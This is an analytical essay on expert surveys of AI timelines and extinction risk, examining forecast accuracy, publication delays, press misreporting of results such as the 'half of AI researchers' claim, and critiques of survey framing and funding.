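Experts already disagreed widely on this question in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel how likely AI was to solve or help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that a quarter of the experts put the chance at about 81% or more, and another quarter put it at about 30% or less.

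The panel is a useful complement to ESPAI because the institute questions the same people often and asks many questions that will be settled soon, so it can find out within a year or two whether they are too cautious. They seem to be so far. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) reports that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Because a benchmark is a fixed set of test problems, these forecasts are much easier to settle than one about folding laundry.

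The panel's long-range forecast nevertheless puts AGI decades away. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median forecast of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, collected in April and May 2026. Its definition of AGI requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100 in the judgment of most panelists, which the median expert considered 80% likely.

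Leaving out that condition makes AGI sound closer than the experts think. An expert who gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, with a median date of 2050 if it does, gives it only a 40% chance by 2050, so her own probability reaches 50% later than that. ESPAI's respondents had given 2042 for HLMI in the 2024 wave, although HLMI includes physical work and should take longer. The panel's definition, condition and membership all differ from ESPAI's, so it is impossible to say how much of the gap is real disagreement.

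### Do experts forecast AI better than other people?

A well-known comparison of expert and non-expert predictions about AI failed because of a mistake in the data. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, 2012) found that experts' published predictions of when AI would match people looked much like everyone else's. When AI Impacts went back to the data, it found that the spreadsheet didn't divide people into experts and non-experts, and that the comparison had used a column that recorded something else. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

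Even if that finding had been sound, it would have shown little about accuracy. Laypeople may give the same dates as experts because they read what experts write, and both groups may be right. Judging accuracy requires forecasts whose dates have passed.

The institute's 2022 tournament, which produced the extinction estimates from Karger and colleagues, supplies some. It demanded more of participants than a survey does. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, superforecasters and experts refined their forecasts over four stages, with rewards for accuracy and prizes for well-argued reasons. For questions about events too far off to check, the organizers used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers.

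These precautions didn't prevent large errors about AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Superforecasters in the tournament had given this about a 2% chance of happening by then, and experts about 9%, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). The experts were less wrong, which suggests that knowing the field helps, but this is only one event, and an expert who routinely overestimated AI progress would also have scored well on it.

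### The 2025 forecasting survey

People who followed AI closely did better at forecasting over a single year. In late 2024 and early 2025, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, invited readers to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published an analysis of the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

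The 421 forecasters came mainly through social media and a newsletter. Most had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters gave it more than a 10% chance of leading to an extremely bad outcome. They were far more worried than ESPAI's respondents and expected much faster progress.

| Question about the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
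| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench, machine learning research problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
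| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The starting values for RE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath include results from o3, which OpenAI announced shortly before the end of 2024. Some people made their forecasts before the announcement.

Epoch AI concludes that the median forecast was mostly right about benchmarks. This is true of RE-Bench and FrontierMath, although the RE-Bench result covers only five of its seven problems. On the other benchmarks, the forecasters did less well than the final scores suggest. They expected Cybench scores to rise by 27 points, but they rose by 47. On OSWorld, they expected about three-quarters of the actual gain.

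SWE-bench Verified was the only benchmark on which the forecasters predicted too high a score. Epoch AI found this puzzling and doubted that faulty questions could have held the scores down. OpenAI has since audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems and found that at least 59.4% of those had tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That comes to about 82 problems, so a model that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%. Some models had seen problems in training and could have passed faulty tests from memory. Still, the forecast of 88% may have been too high more because of the faulty tests than because the forecasters overestimated the models.

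The forecasters also estimated whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave a 60% chance of an increase for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act independently, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All three ratings rose. The Brier score for these answers is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time, though three related questions are too few to judge the forecasters' skill.

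The revenue forecasts were the furthest off, partly because their starting value of $4.7 billion was outdated. It included an OpenAI figure from August 2024, and by the end of that year the companies' combined revenue rate was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling the corrected figure would have given $19.2 billion, but the actual rate grew almost fivefold.

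Even people who expected unusually fast progress underestimated how quickly customers would pay for AI, and they overestimated how much the public would worry about it. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters had worse data on real-world effects than on benchmarks. This gives survey designers a reason to add a few questions about revenue and use. Published figures can settle such questions even if no laboratory chooses to attempt a particular task, such as playing an old video game.

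### From near milestones to HLMI

AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says the results would "naively" put the world on track for HLMI in 2030, since the forecasters were about right on benchmarks and their median date for HLMI was 2030. But in the same survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 and people who expected it later were about equally accurate, so near-term accuracy doesn't show which group is right about HLMI.

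A year of benchmark scores can't easily show which of the two groups is right, because much of their disagreement is about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize. Erdil expects human-level AI to take decades, in part because he thinks benchmarks are a poor measure of how close it is. Two such people can agree on every score for 2026 and still disagree by decades about when HLMI will arrive. Summaries of the survey also differ on what HLMI is. Epoch AI quotes a definition that covers every task, while the AI Futures Project describes it as covering every cognitive task.

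ESPAI respondents in 2016 and 2022 gave almost the same year for HLMI, but one group's milestone forecasts scored respectably and the other's scored badly. Anyone who cites the respectable score in support of the HLMI date therefore also needs to explain why the bad score doesn't count against it.

The HLMI forecast itself has hardly been tested. In 2016 the aggregate forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2025, and it didn't arrive. The respondents had given that outcome a 90% chance, while a skeptic who put HLMI at 1% would have given it 99%. The result therefore favors the skeptic by a factor of only 1.1, which is close to no evidence. The 2023 wave gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027, and if that date passes without HLMI, the result will be just as uninformative.

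Levermore found no evidence on whether people who forecast AI well over a few years also do so over decades. He thinks the 2016 results should move skeptics slightly towards the experts' dates, and a slight shift seems right. Accurate milestone forecasts do at least show that respondents aren't guessing blindly about how fast the field moves. Forecasts of late milestones can also limit how soon HLMI could arrive, because HLMI can't exist while any ordinary job contains a task that machines can't do. If robots still can't fold laundry well and cheaply in a given year, HLMI hasn't arrived, even if machines are very good at mathematics.

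AI Impacts could learn more from the data by scoring individuals. Most people who forecast milestones in 2023 also answered the HLMI question. Once enough of the milestone forecasts can be checked, anyone can use the anonymized answers to compare the HLMI dates of people who forecast well with those of people who forecast badly. Each person dated only about four tasks, which is too few to identify a good forecaster, but comparing groups of several hundred people would average out much of the luck. The comparison would have to adjust for which tasks each person received, since four language tasks are a different test from four robotics tasks.

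## Publishing the results and tracking their use

Readers can't check or use a forecast until the survey team publishes it. The 2016 results came out almost eleven months after the survey closed. AI Impacts posted the 2022 results within a day of closing the survey and the 2023 results after ten weeks, on 4 January 2024, in a blog post accompanied by a full preprint. The 2024 results took about 21 months. The peer-reviewed journal paper covering the 2022 and 2023 waves came out in October 2025, 38 months after the 2022 survey closed and 24 months after the 2023 one.

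### Speed and peer review

In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace defends early release, arguing that journal publication is "costly and slow" and that survey results are much more interesting sooner than later. The 2023 wave supports her argument. The journal version by Grace and colleagues gives the same dates as the January 2024 preprint, 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 2116 for full automation of labor (FAOL). Waiting for the journal would have delayed the results by 21 months and changed neither date. A preprint can also be corrected, and the team revised this one in April 2024.

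The 2022 release was faster, but it caused trouble later. Grace now calls the 2022 blog post "terse" and thinks its thin description of the methods may have led people to underestimate the methods themselves. Critics also objected to the lack of peer review. Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*, an attack on a popular talk about the dangers of AI, argued that it was "not a coincidence" that no peer-reviewed journal had published the survey. A journal has since published it, which undermines the insinuation.

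Grace's other answer is that the method "had essentially been peer reviewed", because the nearly identical 2016 survey had passed peer review. This is fair for the questions and general design, but it doesn't cover errors in a single wave. The 2024 team invited hundreds of people by mistake, which reviewers of the 2016 paper could not have caught.

### What a late release costs

An early survey loses much of its advantage if its results are published late. The 2022 results were useful in 2023, when journalists and campaigners first wanted them, because they were already public. If AI Impacts had taken 21 months to publish them, they would have come out in May 2024.

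The results of the 2024 wave were also slow to come out. In *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in July 2025, AlexChalk (2025) asked for surveys from 2024 or 2025. Grace replied two days later that the 2024 results should be out soon, but they took about fourteen more months. In April 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still gave 2047 as the researchers' date for HLMI, although the answers that moved the date to 2042 were already sixteen months old.

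Even the 2042 date may have been out of date by the time it was published. The HLMI date moved five years earlier in the fourteen months between the third and fourth waves. At that pace, it would have moved another seven or eight years earlier before anyone outside the team read the result. Readers who treat the 2024 wave as current opinion are assuming that this shift didn't happen, but nobody knows whether it did.

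The Forecasting Research Institute works much faster. It opened a survey of its expert panel on 20 April 2026 and had published results by early June. Even so, one question became outdated before the survey closed. It was about the longest software tasks that AI can complete with 80% success. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecasts for the end of 2026 were between three and four hours. On 8 May, near the end of the survey period, METR, which measures this, added a newer model to its results. Panel members who answered in April and in mid-May therefore had different information, so the date of each answer is worth recording.

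Ten weeks was enough to produce a full preprint in 2023, so three months seems a reasonable limit for publishing the main figures, the questionnaire and the response counts. Slower work, such as comparing respondents with non-respondents, can follow.

### Who has used the results

Grace says the paper on the 2016 wave was the 16th most discussed paper of 2017, as ranked by Altmetric, a company that counts mentions of research in the news and on social media. A high rank means that many people mentioned a paper, whether or not they believed it.

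Most later uses of the results are in arguments about when advanced AI will arrive or how dangerous it is. The April 2026 review, which concerns timing, describes 2047 as a "median estimate". The date actually comes from an average of curves, but the error matters little for a 50% date.

Official reports also use expert forecasts, though not always from this series. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a pilot study with forecasters when discussing how much automated research could speed up AI. Participants estimated the chance that, at some point in the next few years, AI would progress as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among experts on AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. ESPAI's closest question is about the speed of technological progress after HLMI, so it is of little help to a government planning for the next few years.

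Press reports have altered the meaning of the results through small changes in wording. IFLScience, Breezy Scroll, Gizmodo and VentureBeat covered the 2023 wave when it came out, and Pillay (2024) summarized it in TIME's profile of Grace.

| Source | What readers learned | What respondents had answered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IFLScience | The mean estimate for extinction or severe disempowerment was 5% | The median was 5% and the mean 16.2% |
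| Breezy Scroll | Almost 58% believe there is a 5% risk | 58% gave a risk of 5% or more |
| Gizmodo | About half of the optimists see a "non-zero" chance of a very bad outcome | 48% of the optimists gave it at least 5% |
| VentureBeat | Many researchers are "increasingly concerned" | The share giving an extremely bad outcome at least 10% fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% |
| Pillay | Researchers "all agree" on the need to prioritize AI safety research | 70% wanted society to prioritize it more |

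Some of these mistakes made AI look more dangerous, but IFLScience, Breezy Scroll and Gizmodo made the respondents seem less worried than they were. Gizmodo also dated the survey to December 2023, two months too late.

AI Impacts has been careless with wording too. Its social media announcement, which DailyAI reproduces, says that a third to a half of respondents "give over 10%", while the paper says "at least" 10%. The difference matters because 10% is a very common answer. In the 2024 wave, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%, so the share who gave more than 10% could be anywhere from 26% to about half.

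A median of 5% means that at least half of the respondents gave 5% or more. Another common mistake is to read it as 5% of researchers. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* warns against this and points out that the mistaken version would be much less alarming.

### The news of autumn 2026

In a September 2026 post, Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people took the post for a blunder or for marketing ahead of the company's stock market listing. To show that such views were not new, Axios listed prominent people who had given similar figures, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton (10–20%). Such a list shows that some well-known people were worried, but it doesn't show how common their view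 was.

Portfolio used ESPAI to make the broader claim that experts' uncertainty about the risks had been measurable for years. That claim is sound, since the median chance of an extremely bad outcome was already 5% in 2016. The late release of the 2024 wave didn't weaken the claim, because respondents answered in December 2024, before the alarming events of summer 2026 could influence them.

Hubinger was talking about extinction within ten years, while the survey's broad question has no time limit and also covers outcomes other than extinction. The 2024 results therefore don't show that half of AI researchers agree with him, even though both figures are "at least 10%" or close to it. No wave has included a question about catastrophe within ten years.

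According to Insider.gr, Bloomberg took its numbers from the Forecasting Research Institute and called the institute's polls the best attempt it knew of. In late spring, the institute asked about a catastrophe caused by AI that kills at least 10% of the world's population. That is a clearer event than "severe disempowerment", but it leaves out futures in which people lose control without mass deaths, so the two figures are not interchangeable.

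Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, instead concludes that "the field can't agree on anything", which leaves outsiders with no consensus to trust. He cites a December 2024 survey, evidently ESPAI's fourth wave, in which a quarter of respondents put the probability of extinction or disempowerment at 1% or less, half put it at 10% or more, and a quarter put it at 25% or more.

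He is right that the median alone doesn't show the very wide spread of answers. But people who disagree about a number can still agree about what to do. A commenter on his article argued that a 2% chance of human extinction and a 17% chance would both justify great efforts to lower the risk. The disagreement matters more for decisions that depend on the exact size of the risk, such as whether to give up large benefits to avoid it.

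Other surveys have led to the opposite headline. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answers "Our survey suggests not". Researchers described their concerns in their own words, and few raised existential risk. But an open question shows what comes to mind first, so failing to mention a danger is weak evidence that someone dismisses it. Only 8.8% of the answers were about misinformation and 7.1% about jobs, yet 86% of ESPAI's respondents in 2023 thought misinformation deserved substantial or extreme concern.

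### "Half of AI researchers"

The most widely repeated claim from the series spread in early 2023. Tristan Harris, who campaigns on the harms of technology, used it in *The AI Dilemma*, a talk he gave with Aza Raskin. His website stated that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance that "humans will go extinct from their inability to control AI". The physicist Max Tegmark repeated a version of it in TIME. In May, *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* (Sundin, 2023) traced the claim to its source.

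The source was the 2022 wave, for which AI Impacts wrote to 4,271 people and received 738 responses. Of the respondents, 162 answered the question about loss of control over AI causing extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and half of those (81) put the probability at 10% or higher.

The claim generalizes from 162 respondents to AI researchers as a whole. It also drops the second half of the outcome, so respondents who feared a permanent loss of power seem to have predicted extinction. And it uses the version of the question with the highest answers, which had a median of 10%, while the 149 people who answered the broad version gave a median of 5%. The historian Yuval Noah Harari made a further mistake in the New York Times, where, according to Sundin, he attributed the answers to "over 700 top academics".

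Sundin's main objection is also mistaken. He divides 162 by 4,271 and gets a response rate of 4%. But the survey software chose at random who saw each question, and people who never saw a question can't have declined to answer it. The response rate for the whole survey was 17%. Only 73% of those respondents reached the end, where this question appeared, so about 13% of the people invited got that far, which is still low enough to criticize.

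Techdirt objects that 81 people can't represent hundreds of thousands of researchers, a count it credits to the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. The size of the field matters very little. If 162 people are a random sample, a result of 50% has a margin of error of about eight points, whether the field has ten thousand members or a million. A more serious concern is that the people who responded may think differently from those who didn't, and a larger sample with the same bias wouldn't fix that.

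The same page had a better-supported result. Of the 559 people who answered the 2022 question about the long-run effects of HLMI, 48% gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad effect, "e.g. human extinction". Harris could have made an accurate claim almost as striking as his own by saying, "In a 2022 survey, nearly half of the AI researchers who responded gave at least a 10% chance that machines able to outdo people at every task would have extremely bad effects, such as human extinction."

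Sundin uses that question to make the opposite case. On average, respondents gave an extremely good effect a 24% chance and an extremely bad one 14%. Fifty people gave the extremely bad effect a chance of 50% or more, while 110 gave the extremely good effect that much. He suggests, with some irony, that one might as well report a 50% chance of paradise. His figures are right and belong in any full account, but they don't contradict the 48%, because a person can think an extremely good effect is more likely than an extremely bad one and still give the bad one a 10% chance.

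Harris presented the claim with a comparison, asking whether you would board an airplane if half of the engineers who built it gave it a 10% chance of crashing. Sundin replied that there is no airplane yet, or even a blueprint, and that the respondents are like the Wright brothers being asked about the safety of a jumbo jet. His reply is a good reason to doubt the precision of the 10%, but not a reason to feel safe, since passengers wouldn't be reassured to hear that nobody understood the design. Harris's comparison also fails because most of the respondents don't build the most advanced systems.

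The 2024 results are closer to Harris's claim than the 2022 results. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of 1,489 respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. Anyone repeating the claim today would still need to add "who responded" and "or similarly severe disempowerment".

### Should guesses guide policy?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, received an invitation to take the survey in 2023, read the questions and declined. He told Scientific American that he doubted most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis" and that he would rather see money go to research that assesses each risk and benefit.

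Grace gives two replies in the AI Impacts FAQ. The first is that researchers' answers show that some people who work in AI are worried about existential risk, even if the numbers they give are only guesses. People have often assumed that nobody in the field is worried, which would be a strong reason for the public to relax if it were true.

This reply is convincing because it holds whatever the response rate was. In 2023, 38% of 2,704 respondents, or about a thousand published researchers, gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. That refutes the belief that nobody is worried, but it doesn't show whether the worried researchers are right. It also doesn't show that they are a majority, because that depends on the people who didn't respond.

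Her second reply is that guessing is unavoidable. A government that rushes or regulates a technology is acting on a guess about the size of the benefits and harms, even if nobody writes that guess down. She argues that where no trustworthy model exists, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the decision-maker's unstated guesses.

Policymakers have to guess, but AI researchers aren't necessarily the best people to ask. The chance of a catastrophe depends partly on how companies, armies and governments behave, and publishing at a machine learning conference doesn't give anyone special insight into that. Researchers do have expertise in technical milestones, but their forecasts of them have a mixed record. Critics who cite the poor record of expert polls therefore have a good case against relying on the exact figures, but researchers who forecast poorly can still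 report accurately that they are worried.

Grace makes weaker claims for the numbers than many people who quote them. She calls them rough estimates and says the best response is often urgent and more dedicated analysis of the issues they raise. Dietterich wants something close to that, and the two disagree mainly about whether publishing the guesses first helps bring about such analysis or gives people an excuse to skip it.

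Another commenter on Hanania's article points out that a low estimate of risk may already assume regulation. If a respondent gives catastrophe only a 2% chance because she expects governments to restrict dangerous AI in time, her estimate isn't evidence that restrictions are unnecessary. ESPAI's risk questions don't specify what governments will do, so respondents have to make their own assumptions. Asking half of them to assume no new regulation would show how much their estimates depend on those assumptions.

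### Framing and funders

Dietterich also objects that many of the questions come from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some tell respondents to assume that HLMI will be built. The question on long-run effects does tell them to assume this. But the questions about extinction or disempowerment don't, and in 2023 their average answers were higher (14–19%) than the average for the long-run question (9%). If the assumption inflated the risk figures, we would expect the long-run question to have the higher average.

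Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part. He complained of "baseless speculation" about extinction with no mechanism specified, and he thinks this distracts from urgent present-day problems. The missing mechanism does limit how useful the answers are, because a government that learns only that the median is 5% can't tell whether to worry about engineered viruses, autonomous weapons or something else.

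Grace replied to Scientific American that at least one survey should find out whether most researchers take existential risk seriously, and that different concerns "add together as an emphasis to be careful". In the FAQ she adds that half of the respondents in 2023 answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before they saw any mention of extinction. Respondents expressed more concern about these risks than about extinction, but editors still put the 5% in their headlines. AI Impacts can't control the headlines, but after three waves it could predict them and place the results on misinformation beside those on extinction.

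The argument about money concerns AI Impacts' funders, which include Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds, according to Scientific American. Both are connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, told the magazine that more and more people were reconsidering whether the movement should set the agenda for AI regulation.

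Besides arguing that she has little incentive to please funders, Grace points out that she has written at length about arguments against the idea that AI will drive humanity extinct. She also says that opinions within AI Impacts are "more all over the place than people think". These replies count against the charge that the team adjusts its results, as does some of what AI Impacts has published, including a fall in several risk figures in 2023 and a reanalysis that made the main date 26 years later.

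Funders can shape a survey without influencing the team that runs it, by choosing a team that already finds their questions important. Even if everyone is honest, the choice of questions can then reflect what the team and its funders care about. In 2023, for example, the team used four wordings to ask for the probability of catastrophe, but asked respondents to rate how much concern harms such as misinformation and inequality deserved. The best remedy is for people with other interests to run their own surveys or pay for questions in this one.

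Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, raised a similar concern about the choice of venues. The list omits FAccT and AIES, the leading conferences on the ethics of AI, whose authors study harm from AI. Adding them would take little effort, but the survey team would have to report the new authors' answers separately to keep the waves comparable. Mitchell also guessed that busy senior people answer less often, and the low response rate among highly cited researchers in 2023 supports her guess.

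### A checklist for reporting a result

Anyone who quotes a figure from such a survey can avoid most of these mistakes by including the following:

- How many people answered that particular question, and what share of those invited took part in the survey.
- The outcome in the words of the question. "Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" can't be shortened to "extinction", and "at least 10%" can't become "10%" or "over 10%".
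- The results for every version of the question, or at least the lowest and the highest.
- The spread of answers, such as the values that cut off the lowest and highest quarters, and whether the central figure is a mean or a median.
- The month in which people answered, as well as the month of publication.

A summary of the 2024 wave can fit in three sentences: "In December 2024, 1,489 authors from six leading AI venues answered one of three questions about the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%; a quarter of respondents answered 1% or less, and a quarter answered 25% or more. About one in ten of those invited took part, and the results came out in September 2026." The summary should then give the median for each version of the question, because the pooled median doesn't show any difference between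 them.
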